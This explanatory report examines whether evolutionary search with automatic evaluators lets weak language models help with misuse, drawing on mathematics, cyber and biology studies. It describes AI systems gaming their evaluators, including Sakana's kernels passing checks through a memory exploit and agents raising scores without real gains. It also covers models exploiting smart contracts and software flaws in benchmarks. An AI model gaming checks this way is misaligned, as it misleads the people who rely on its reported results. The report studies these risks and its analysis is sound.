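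The evaluator can run on the customer's own computers, which send the scores back to Google. Google still handles the programs and the description of the problem, so it could in principle notice a harmful project. When a person runs open-source software with a downloaded model, no company receives the programs or the description.

OpenEvolve is a free, open-source system based on AlphaEvolve. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used it on a problem about grids of zeros and ones. The goal is to place as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine places where they cross. For a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, they found an arrangement with 116 ones. Other mathematicians had already proved that no arrangement could have more, so 116 is the maximum. Bhan and colleagues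 settled two other sizes in the same way, for about $15 to $30 per size.

Bhan and colleagues also set lower bounds for 41 other sizes, for which they know of no earlier published bounds. On seven sizes where the answer was already known, the system matched it four times and fell short three times. They didn't run an ordinary solver on the open cases, so it isn't clear how much better the system did than such a solver would have.

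The costs in these studies look low partly because of what they leave out:

| System | What the money paid for | Reported cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch with StarCoder | One search for an admissible set | $800–$1,400 | Repeating searches that fail |
| AlphaProof Nexus | One solved Erdős problem | A few hundred dollars | Searches on 344 unsolved problems |
| OpenEvolve | One grid size | $15–$30 | Earlier experiments to design the search |
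| Sander's system | 14 rounds on 12 packing problems | $27.72 | Writing the starting solver |
| ShinkaEvolve or simple sampling | One AlphaEvolve problem | $20 | The computers that ran the programs |

None of the figures includes the time people spent choosing the problem, writing the evaluator and deciding how to represent a solution. The studies of FunSearch and of simple sampling both suggest that this work has a large effect on the result. An individual can now afford the computing but may not be able to do this work.

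### How weak the model can be

Small models can be useful when there is plenty of room for improvement. Peng and Wang (2026), in *OptiArena*, gave 12 models five chances each to improve programs that play games such as Othello and Connect 4. An evaluator ran each new version and reported the results. Starting from deliberately weak programs, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on average (0.67), and Gemma-4-26B, a small model that anyone can download, came second (0.61). In 24 of 60 cases, the model added a well-known algorithm that the starting program lacked.

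The models had much more trouble improving programs that were already competent. The final program was better than the starting one in 8 of 60 cases, worse in 5 and unchanged in 47. Each round of editing cost about a tenth of a cent with Gemma and 26 cents with Gemini. Peng and Wang ran each combination of model and game only once, so the exact ranking may not hold. But the results suggest that a cheap model can help a beginner catch up with existing methods more reliably than it can help an expert go beyond them, which is worrying if the existing methods are dangerous enough.

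Bhan and colleagues noticed a similar pattern within a single search. Cheaper models could write a basic program for filling the grid, but it took a stronger model to get close to the best possible number of ones.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the simple agent on the nine Erdős problems with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and neither solved any. AlphaProof didn't solve any by itself either. All of them had the same checker as the agent that solved all nine.

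StarCoder helped to beat a mathematical record, while Gemini 3.0 Flash, a far more capable model, did not prove any Erdős problems, because the tasks were different. StarCoder's search had a skeleton and a graded score, so it could build on small improvements. An Erdős problem needs a complete proof, and Lean's error messages can't supply a missing idea.

A good check can therefore greatly improve the results from a weak model, but not if the model's success rate is close to zero. The same model can benefit in one case and not in another, depending on the task and on how much help the evaluator gives along the way.

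## What happens when the evaluator is wrong?

A system like AlphaEvolve keeps whatever scores highest, so one mistake in the evaluator can misdirect the whole search. A candidate that exploits the mistake can score higher than any real solution could. Once it outscores every valid candidate, the system puts it into new prompts and builds on it.

The earlier formula for false passes assumed that the person picks a passing candidate at random. A graded score ranks the candidates, so one that exploits a flaw to outscore every genuine solution comes first. Suppose one candidate in a million does this. A search through 1,000 candidates has a 0.1 percent chance of including such an exploit, and a search through a million has a 63 percent chance. The longer search is also more likely to contain an excellent genuine solution, but the system will rank it below any exploit.

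An evaluator can be wrong because its code has a bug, it checks the wrong thing, or it relies on a simulator that differs from reality. Each problem requires a different remedy.

### Loopholes in numerical scores

Georgiev and colleagues ran into a bug of this kind on the first problem they tried with AlphaEvolve. The score measured how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, and mathematicians had already proved that it can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score. The evaluator estimated areas under curves numerically, and its errors on these functions inflated their scores.

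Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A curve that is zero everywhere except for a very thin spike at each of those points has almost no area under it, but the evaluator will compute a large one. Nobody would draw such a curve by accident, but a search that rewards large estimates can easily produce one.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are flat except for jumps at fixed intervals. A computer can calculate the overlaps of a step function exactly, leaving no gaps between sample points to exploit. They had used this restriction on several similar problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

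Other loopholes came from conditions that have to hold everywhere. If a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it at a thousand points, the function can dip below zero between two of those points. Some programs also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

More accurate evaluators tend to be slower. For one problem, the team tried a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals and a slower one that used exact fractions. The fast one let some wrong candidates through. For the problem about balls touching a central ball, they used rounded decimals during the search and accepted an arrangement if its total overlap was below about 10^-20. An overlap that small let them prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

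A surprising score can be correct. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the team thought they knew which values of two constants made an inequality true. To confirm this, they used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that ruled out all the other values, but it couldn't rule out some of them. The evaluator was right, and the team had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. This led them to conjecture two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

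### Fast programs that did no work

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It combined language models with evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs that carry out the calculations of AI models on graphics processors. Sakana said its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard software library.

Some of the kernels turned out to be bogus. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined them and pointed out that the system had cheated the evaluation. In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It apologised, strengthened the evaluator and promised to revise the paper.

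*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a memory exploit. KernelBench is a set of kernel-writing tasks, and its evaluator compares each new kernel's output with that of a trusted program. A kernel that does nothing can pass, because the evaluator reads the kernel's output from a region of memory that still contains the trusted program's answer. Such a kernel also gets a better time than any kernel that does the computation.

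In other cases, the model wrote a kernel but never used it, or called an existing library function to do the work. The Stanford lab added tests and a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed makes sense, but new exploits appeared after it fixed the known ones.

Sakana AI's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's check with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The company built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions. It still reports kernels that beat PyTorch on the stricter benchmark, so the method did produce some real improvements.

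### Why Epoch AI asks for formal proofs

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures from Erdős's problems, all open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Two earlier benchmarks used problems with answers that a computer can check directly. Adamczewski and Bloom say they didn't choose such problems because those checks can accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

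The first of these benchmarks, HorizonMath, includes problems whose answer is an exact formula for a number. Its evaluator accepts a formula if the value agrees with the known digits. A model could cheat by copying the digits, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject copied constants. A wrong formula could still match by coincidence, and HorizonMath recommends treating accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them.

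The second, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a separate hand-written verifier for each of its 50 problems. It lost two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. These verifiers can also only confirm that a proposed object works, so if no such object exists, no submission can pass. The benchmark's developers estimate that no such object exists for 10 to 40 percent of the problems.

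With formal proofs, one checker works for every problem, and a model can also succeed by disproving a conjecture. Formal proofs suit the many open problems that ask for a general proof rather than a checkable object.

The drawback is that a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of code to formalise, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

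Epoch AI also had to prevent cheating. A model could prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or add the answer as an assumption. The benchmark catches these with Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers. Comparator checks the statement and its definitions against a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions and rechecks the proof from scratch.

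### Bugs in the proof checker

Comparator still relies on Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks each logical step (unrelated to graphics-processor kernels). In July 2026, this kernel turned out to have a serious bug. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, reports that Ramana Kumar had published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Both Lean and the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

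Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug that made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers say that they issued a fix within an hour of the report and that the false disproof was written with AI assistance.

According to Lean's release notes (2026) for the version with the fix, the exploit worked even against Comparator. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. An accidental mistake is unlikely to get past two independent checkers, but someone who can test proofs against both can look for an invalid one that both accept.

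Another flaw came to light in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short nonsense proof of the theorem, whose real proof is very long. This flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that handles text, and the company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The notes for Lean's September release list fixes for three kernel bugs, possibly including the July bug, that testers found by using AI to attack the software.

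Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the July exploit, "This is going to keep happening." He thinks AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. Epoch AI accepts that Lean must still have bugs, but expects false passes to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise. However, a false proof of an obscure result might not attract the attention that a three-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does.

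### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus worked on show how easily a statement can differ from the intended question. Both concern the *density* of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to the set.

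For some sets, this share never settles on a single value. One in nine of the numbers up to 999,999 begins with the digit 1, but about five in nine of the numbers up to 1,999,999 do. The share keeps swinging between these two values as the numbers get larger. Mathematicians call the bottom of the swing the *lower density* and the top the *upper density*. If the share does settle, the value it settles on is the *natural density*.

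The original problems used the word "density" without specifying which kind. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their system first found proofs that used natural density, which exposed the ambiguity. The amended problems specify lower density in one and upper density in the other, and the system solved both again.

The answer to the second problem depends on the definition of density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system disproved the conjecture for natural density and proved it for upper density, and the lower-density version is still open. Lean checked both proofs correctly.

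Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that the nine statements the system solved come from only seven Erdős problems. They count four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Two others are still open because the system settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

Something similar happened with a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the challenge lay in the complex-valued version. The researchers then found a possible counterexample to that version numerically, and the system proved that it worked.

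Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare each solved Erdős statement with the original question. For the conjectures about number sequences, the system first had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. This catches a badly wrong definition with little effort, but a definition can match those terms and still be wrong later.

An evaluator can also check the wrong thing by testing cases that are too small. Georgiev and colleagues describe a problem about how certain sets of numbers behave as they grow without limit. AlphaEvolve found sets of about 30,000 numbers that seemed to beat the best known growth rate. The team concluded that this advantage existed only because the sets were small. It depended on log log N, where N is the size of the set. That value is about 2.3 for 30,000 numbers and only 5.4 for 10^100, so no practical test could have shown the advantage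 disappearing.

### Simulators that differ from reality

A bug-free simulator that measures the right quantity can still give the wrong answer, because real conditions differ from the simulated ones. FunSearch's packing rules, for example, suited only the kind of batch its evaluator simulated. Google guarded against this problem by measuring the savings from AlphaEvolve's scheduling function in its data centres.

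*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines this problem in thousands of attempts by AI agents to improve graphics kernels and other algorithms. The researchers hid a set of realistic tasks from the agents and compared performance on those tasks with the score the agents were trying to raise. They describe agents that raised that score without doing better on the realistic tasks, and sometimes while doing worse.

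This kind of error can be hard to find by reading the evaluator's code, because the code may do what its author intended. Someone has to compare the evaluator's predictions with real measurements.

### Which safeguards help

| Safeguard | Bug in the check | Check of the wrong thing | Simulator that differs from reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Removes rounding errors only | No help | No help |
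| Independent second checker | Catches bugs that the two checkers don't share | Helps only if its author works from the original question | Helps only if it uses different data or assumptions |
| Proof assistant such as Lean | Removes most bugs, apart from those in its own software | No help | No help |
| Real-world trial | Catches bugs that affect the result | Catches the error if the trial measures what the user wants | Catches the error if the trial is realistic |

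Sakana's problem was how the evaluator handled memory, so exact arithmetic would not have helped. An independent checker that kept a separate copy of the right answer might have caught the kernels that did nothing. But two checkers that work from the same mistaken statement of the problem will accept the same wrong answer.

A proof assistant can show that a program meets its specification, but not that a simulated machine or chemical reaction behaves like the real one, because that depends on facts about the world. The most reliable safeguards are therefore available mainly in mathematics and software, where people can state precisely what they want.

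### Running a search with an imperfect evaluator

Writing a good evaluator takes skill. Georgiev's team included some of the world's leading mathematicians, and AlphaEvolve still found loopholes in their scores. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, lists designing evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the mathematician's remaining jobs. A beginner who asks a language model to write the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the result is correct.

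Evaluator mistakes also do more harm as the search gets stronger. A bigger search tries more candidates, and a more capable model is better at finding exploits, so an evaluator that worked well with a weak model may fail with a better one.

A flawed evaluator is much less of a problem when real-world trials are cheap. Suppose a search returns ten candidates, nine that exploit the flaw and one that works. If a trial costs $5, the person can test all ten for $50 and keep the one that works. If every candidate fails, the person at least learns that the evaluator needs fixing. If each trial costs $50,000 or takes a year, the same flaw could ruin the project.

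People who publish their work also get help from strangers. A Twitter user exposed Sakana's bogus kernels, and Gopinathan reported the Lean bug three days after the false disproof appeared. Someone planning harm can't easily ask the public to check the evaluator, so they would have to find its mistakes alone or through trials.

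## Which harmful tasks come with a cheap and truthful check?

Among harmful tasks, finding ways to break into software comes closest to having a cheap and reliable check. A person who suspects a security flaw can test for it by running the program. In chemistry and biology, a computer can score a design in seconds, but only slow and expensive laboratory tests can show whether the design works.

The four main ways to check a candidate are to run the software, simulate a physical system, use a *learned predictor* (a model that estimates a property from past measurements), and test the candidate in a laboratory or in the field. The costs and delays in this table are rough ranges.

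| | Running software | Simulating a physical system | Learned predictor | Laboratory or field test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test | Cents to a few dollars | Cents to thousands of dollars | Less than a cent | Materials, equipment and skilled work every time |
| Delay | Seconds to an hour | Seconds to days | Seconds or less | Days to months |
| Risk of a false pass | Low if the copy matches the real target | Depends on how well the simulator matches reality | High for designs unlike the training data | Low for the property that the test measures |
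| Graded score | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Share of the harmful goal | One step, occasionally all of it | One step | One property | One step in a laboratory, more in the field |

The last row is easy to overlook. Most harmful projects have several steps, and a perfect check on one step does not test the others.

### Running the software

An attack on software usually needs a flaw in a program and an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker with a copy of the program can test both in private, as often as they like.

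A good check of this kind is hard to fool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws. The model has to make the flawed program crash, and a crash counts only if the repaired version doesn't crash on the same input. This rule excludes most crashes unrelated to the flaw. A check can also give partial credit. ExploitBench, another benchmark in the review, gives an attack up to 16 points depending on how much it achieves.

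The largest public demonstration was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, describes these systems as fully autonomous. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of them (86 percent) and repaired 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent of the planted flaws.

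DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost of the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 paid for 1.9 million queries to language models and the rest for computing. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws. A single team might have paid less, because all seven teams were searching the same code. These figures measure what the combined systems could do. They don't measure the uplift from the language models, because they don't show how many of the flaws conventional tools would have found alone.

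### What happens without the check

The security researcher Sean Heelan tried a language model on the same kind of problem with no automatic check at all. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, describes giving OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux operating system. The code contained a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model had no tools and couldn't run anything. It analysed the same code 100 times:

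- In 8 runs, it found the flaw.
- In 66 runs, it reported that there was no flaw.
- In 28 runs, it reported a flaw that wasn't real.

The published figures add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain the small discrepancy. Only 8 of the 36 reports, about 22 percent, were right. At a success rate of 8 percent, 36 runs would give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct report, but somebody would still have to recognise it among the false ones.

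Heelan could tell real flaws from false ones by reading the model's reports. When the model received about 12,000 lines of code instead of 3,300, it found the known flaw in only 1 run out of 100, but its other reports included a real flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. Heelan estimated about one useful report for every 50 useless ones. A beginner with the same reports would probably have missed the new flaw.

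Heelan wrote in reply to a reader that if solutions can be verified, "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates 99% nonsense". Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the known flaw in 3 of 100 runs, so a check would have made it useful too. Claude Sonnet 3.5 didn't find the flaw in any of 100 runs, so a check would not have helped.

### When the score is the money

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money without a person in charge. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The work came out of a research programme with Anthropic. In the tests, AI models attacked copies of the contracts on simulated blockchains, so nobody lost money.

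This benchmark is unusual because its evaluator measures almost exactly what a thief wants. It runs the model's exploit and checks whether the attacker gains more than a small minimum amount of money. The amount gained also serves as a score. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, but a pass/fail check would have scored them the same.

A simulated blockchain also matches the real one much more closely than a simulated machine or cell matches its original, because a blockchain is software with public contents, so anyone can make a working copy.

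With eight attempts at each contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405. Some of these attacks may have appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of those. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, exploited every contract it was tested on, so the benchmark is now nearly useless for measuring the best models.

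Xiao and colleagues also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, giving each model one attempt per contract. Each model found two new flaws. The GPT-5 runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw. The average exploit would have taken $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per exploit. Two finds are too few to show whether such a search would make money in general. But the flaws were real, and four days after the models found one of them, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

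Most of the 2,849 contracts probably had no profitable flaw, which would help explain why the search succeeded on only 2. As with the Erdős problems, a broad search like this suits a thief who doesn't mind which contract to steal from, but not someone who wants to attack one particular company.

Extra attempts also helped the newest models less than they helped models from a year earlier. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to newer models finding the best approach sooner, and filtering matters less once a model usually succeeds on its first try.

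### A model that checks its own findings

Epoch AI reviewed whether Claude Mythos Preview was as large an advance in hacking as Anthropic had suggested, and concluded that it was for writing exploits. Across about fifteen benchmarks, the model was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence was less clear for finding flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, got one minor flaw and four false reports from the model.

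The startup AISLE claims that some small models that anyone can download can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Finding those flaws may still have required Mythos, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. In Heelan's experiment, the model's success rate fell from 8 percent to 1 percent when it had more code to read.

Epoch AI thinks that the skills of finding flaws and writing exploits are connected. A model that can write a working exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which reduces false reports. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false reports there were. Heelan had to supply the judgement that o3 lacked, but a model with the right tools can do much of the checking itself, so its user needs less skill for both defence and attack.

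### From one flaw to a whole attack

Finding and exploiting a flaw is often only the beginning of an attack. The intruder may still have to move between several machines unnoticed.

Testers simulate this with networks of practice machines and score a model by how many steps of an attack it completes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on such simulations. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI, and no other model had completed it. But Quinn reported in a news article that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

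A practice network is a less truthful check than a copy of a program, because it may not include the victim's alarms or the people who respond to them. An attacker can also crash a private copy of a program a thousand times, but a failed attempt on a real network may alert its owner and end the attack. A low success rate is therefore a bigger obstacle for the later steps of an attack than for the first one.

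### Defenders can run the same checks

A program's maintainers can do nearly everything an attacker can do with a copy of it, often before they release it. Xiao and colleagues designed their agent so that developers could use it to test their own contracts. DARPA required all seven teams to release their systems as open-source software and paid the teams to keep using them. By March 2026, the teams had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

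Project Glasswing was much larger. Anthropic said its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month, and several found flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser during 2025, and 423 in April 2026. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Mozilla credited more capable models and better techniques for separating real flaws from noise.

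Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of the possible flaws it found as serious. Anthropic and six outside firms then examined 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90 percent, the news site Help Net Security reported. In Heelan's experiment a year earlier, only about 22 percent of reports were right. The two figures come from different code and methods, so they don't measure progress, but a maintainer would much rather receive Anthropic's reports.

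Defenders have more work to do after they confirm a flaw. Five months into the project, only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, according to the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic explained that people have to review each finding, which limits the pace. After that, someone has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it.

An attacker needs only one working exploit, so the same easily run check may help attackers sooner than it helps defenders. This may be true even though one fix stops every attacker from using a flaw.

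### Simulating a physical system

A simulator of a physical system can also test thousands of designs without anyone building them, and it usually gives each one a graded score. Designs that score well may still fail in reality, just as FunSearch's packing rules failed on unfamiliar batches.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a materials scientist looking for a new catalyst among a near-infinite number of possible structures. AlphaEvolve, the company's own system, can search them and rank the best, but the top-scoring candidates are "leads, not final results", because somebody still has to make the material and measure it. This fits with its developers' decision to leave out tasks that need manual experiments.

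Simulators are most trustworthy where people have compared them with many real measurements. A person planning harm would rarely have measurements of anything like their design, and getting them would require the physical tests that the simulator was supposed to replace. Data is a problem for honest researchers too. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that larger and more complex experiments need more complex simulators, and that the data to train those is hard to get.

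How much a simulator saves on laboratory tests depends heavily on its false-pass rate. In the earlier example with the $500 test, a computer check that passed 1 percent of wrong candidates cut the cost of a success to about $5,500. If it passed 20 percent, each success would take about 201 laboratory tests and cost about $100,000. The person may not be able to tell which rate applies until they have paid for many tests.

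### A toxicity score in reverse

The best-known example of misuse with a learned predictor dates from 2022. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used machine learning to design possible drugs. Its software, which wasn't a language model, generated molecules, and a predictor estimated how toxic each one would be so that the search could avoid the dangerous ones.

When a security conference asked the company to discuss how its technology could be misused, its researchers reversed the preference so that the software favoured toxicity. The software produced its designs in under six hours, according to Tech Brew (2022). The predictor rated thousands of designs at least as toxic as a known nerve agent, according to the summary by Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, a podcast with two of the researchers. Urbina,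 Lentzos and colleagues (2022) published the result as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*.

All of these results were predictions. The researchers didn't make or test any of the molecules. The abstract by Urbina and colleagues calls the work a "computational proof", which is accurate if it means the software could run in reverse. The work doesn't prove that the designs were toxic, so Tech Brew's phrase "deadly designs" goes further than the evidence.

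Nobody knows how many of the predictions were right, because none were tested. A search that keeps the highest scores also keeps the predictor's worst overestimates, for the same reason that AlphaEvolve collected functions with impossibly high scores. The score also covered only toxicity, not whether anyone could make the substance or what would happen if they tried to use it.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) responded to the episode by calling the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This is in effect an argument about uplift, since a list of new designs adds little if weapons are already known and the hard part is making them. The argument is weaker against a system that also helps make the weapons, which this one didn't.

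Learned predictors can be more useful when their predictions come with a measure of confidence. Google DeepMind says that scientists value AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, partly because it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. A user can then act on the high-confidence parts and test the rest. Getting a model to report its confidence accurately on more open-ended scientific questions is still an unsolved problem.

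### Three out of five in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is a system of language models that proposes scientific ideas, criticises them and ranks them in a tournament. People have followed up its proposals with experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 203 research goals, the ratings of the system's ideas kept rising the longer it ran. But the ratings came from the system's own comparisons, and the researchers caution that they aren't based on any independent truth.

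The researchers needed laboratory tests to find out whether the ideas were any good. They asked Co-Scientist which existing drugs might work against a type of leukaemia. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells. Co-Scientist then looked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Specialists picked three, and one worked. On a third task, about liver scarring, two of its three proposals worked in tests on human liver tissue.

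That makes six successes from eleven tests, which would be a remarkable rate for a search that starts from thousands of drugs. At about two tests per success, this matters a great deal when each test is expensive. Google DeepMind adds that a Stanford scientist who specialises in the liver problem had picked two drugs from his own reading, and neither showed any benefit. However, five drugs are too few to compare the scientist fairly with the AI.

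The experts also contributed to the successes. They reduced 30 suggestions to five before anyone ran an experiment, and nobody tested the other 25. Earlier evidence had already suggested that at least some of the leukaemia drugs might work. A beginner with the same list would have had to test many more or choose at random.

A test on cells is also only one step towards a treatment. One of the three successful leukaemia drugs had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial with patients who had received many other treatments, although Co-Scientist suggested using it at a different stage of the disease. The result can even depend on which cells the researchers use. They tried seven drug combinations on two kinds of leukaemia cell. In the first kind, most combinations were more effective than the separate drugs would suggest. In the second, some combinations worked well, but in others the drugs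 interfered with each other.

Gottweis and colleagues didn't test more ideas because they thought large-scale laboratory validation would take an infeasible amount of time and resources. Another result shows how much faster proposing an idea can be than checking it. A team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. Without the team's unpublished experiments, that explanation would have been one of five plausible ideas.

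### 153 beginners in a laboratory

The best public evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial held in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the best models of the time from three companies, with the usual safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet.

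| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but the trial turned out to be too small to rule out an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with the models and 19 percent without. So few people succeeded in either group that even a doubling of the odds would probably have gone unnoticed.

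Other measures point to a modest benefit. Participants with the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The trial shows how models perform when their answers are mostly unfiltered. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but the work took days and the study lasted eight weeks, so they couldn't try hundreds of answers and keep the best. On one of the tasks, the models often gave incorrect advice. Participants who used them asked for their first materials sooner than the others did, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

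Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. On the one task where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison, participants who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from a written explanation.

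In some ways, the participants had it easier than a person acting alone would, with a fully equipped laboratory and staff who measured the samples they handed in. But they could work for only four hours a day and couldn't ask anyone for help. The models were also much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, particularly if people build better tools around the models.

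### Where honest scientists get stuck

If testing is what limits beginners, it should limit professionals too, and a September 2026 survey suggests it does. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that scientists who use AI save nearly seven hours a week on average. But as some stages of research became easier, the bottleneck moved to later ones, such as physical experiments and checking.

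Hall reports that 44 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. Among those who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. The scientists were describing their own work, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Still, even people with laboratories, colleagues and funding report the same shortage.

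The shortage could ease if machines did the experiments. Google DeepMind and several other companies are investing in automated laboratories, which could test many candidates without a person running each test. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories can so far handle only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. They can also be prohibitively expensive.

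Automation would reduce the labour in each test more than the waiting time. As Google DeepMind points out, cells still need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. A laboratory can run many tests side by side, but a search like AlphaEvolve's has to wait for one round of results before starting the next. If a round takes two weeks, 15 rounds take about seven months.

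## Does the step from mathematics to misuse hold, and what must an inability argument then show?

The argument that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve matter for misuse has five steps:

1. These systems got dependable results from models that were usually wrong, because an evaluator threw out the wrong candidates.
2. An evaluator works the same way whatever its user intends.
3. Some people who want to do harm have an evaluator for at least one step of their plan.
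4. Some of those people could therefore get dependable results on that step from a model that usually fails at it.
5. So when a model usually fails a task on its own, the failure doesn't show that the model gives these people no uplift.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Support for the third comes mainly from software, because dependable tests in chemistry and biology need a laboratory.

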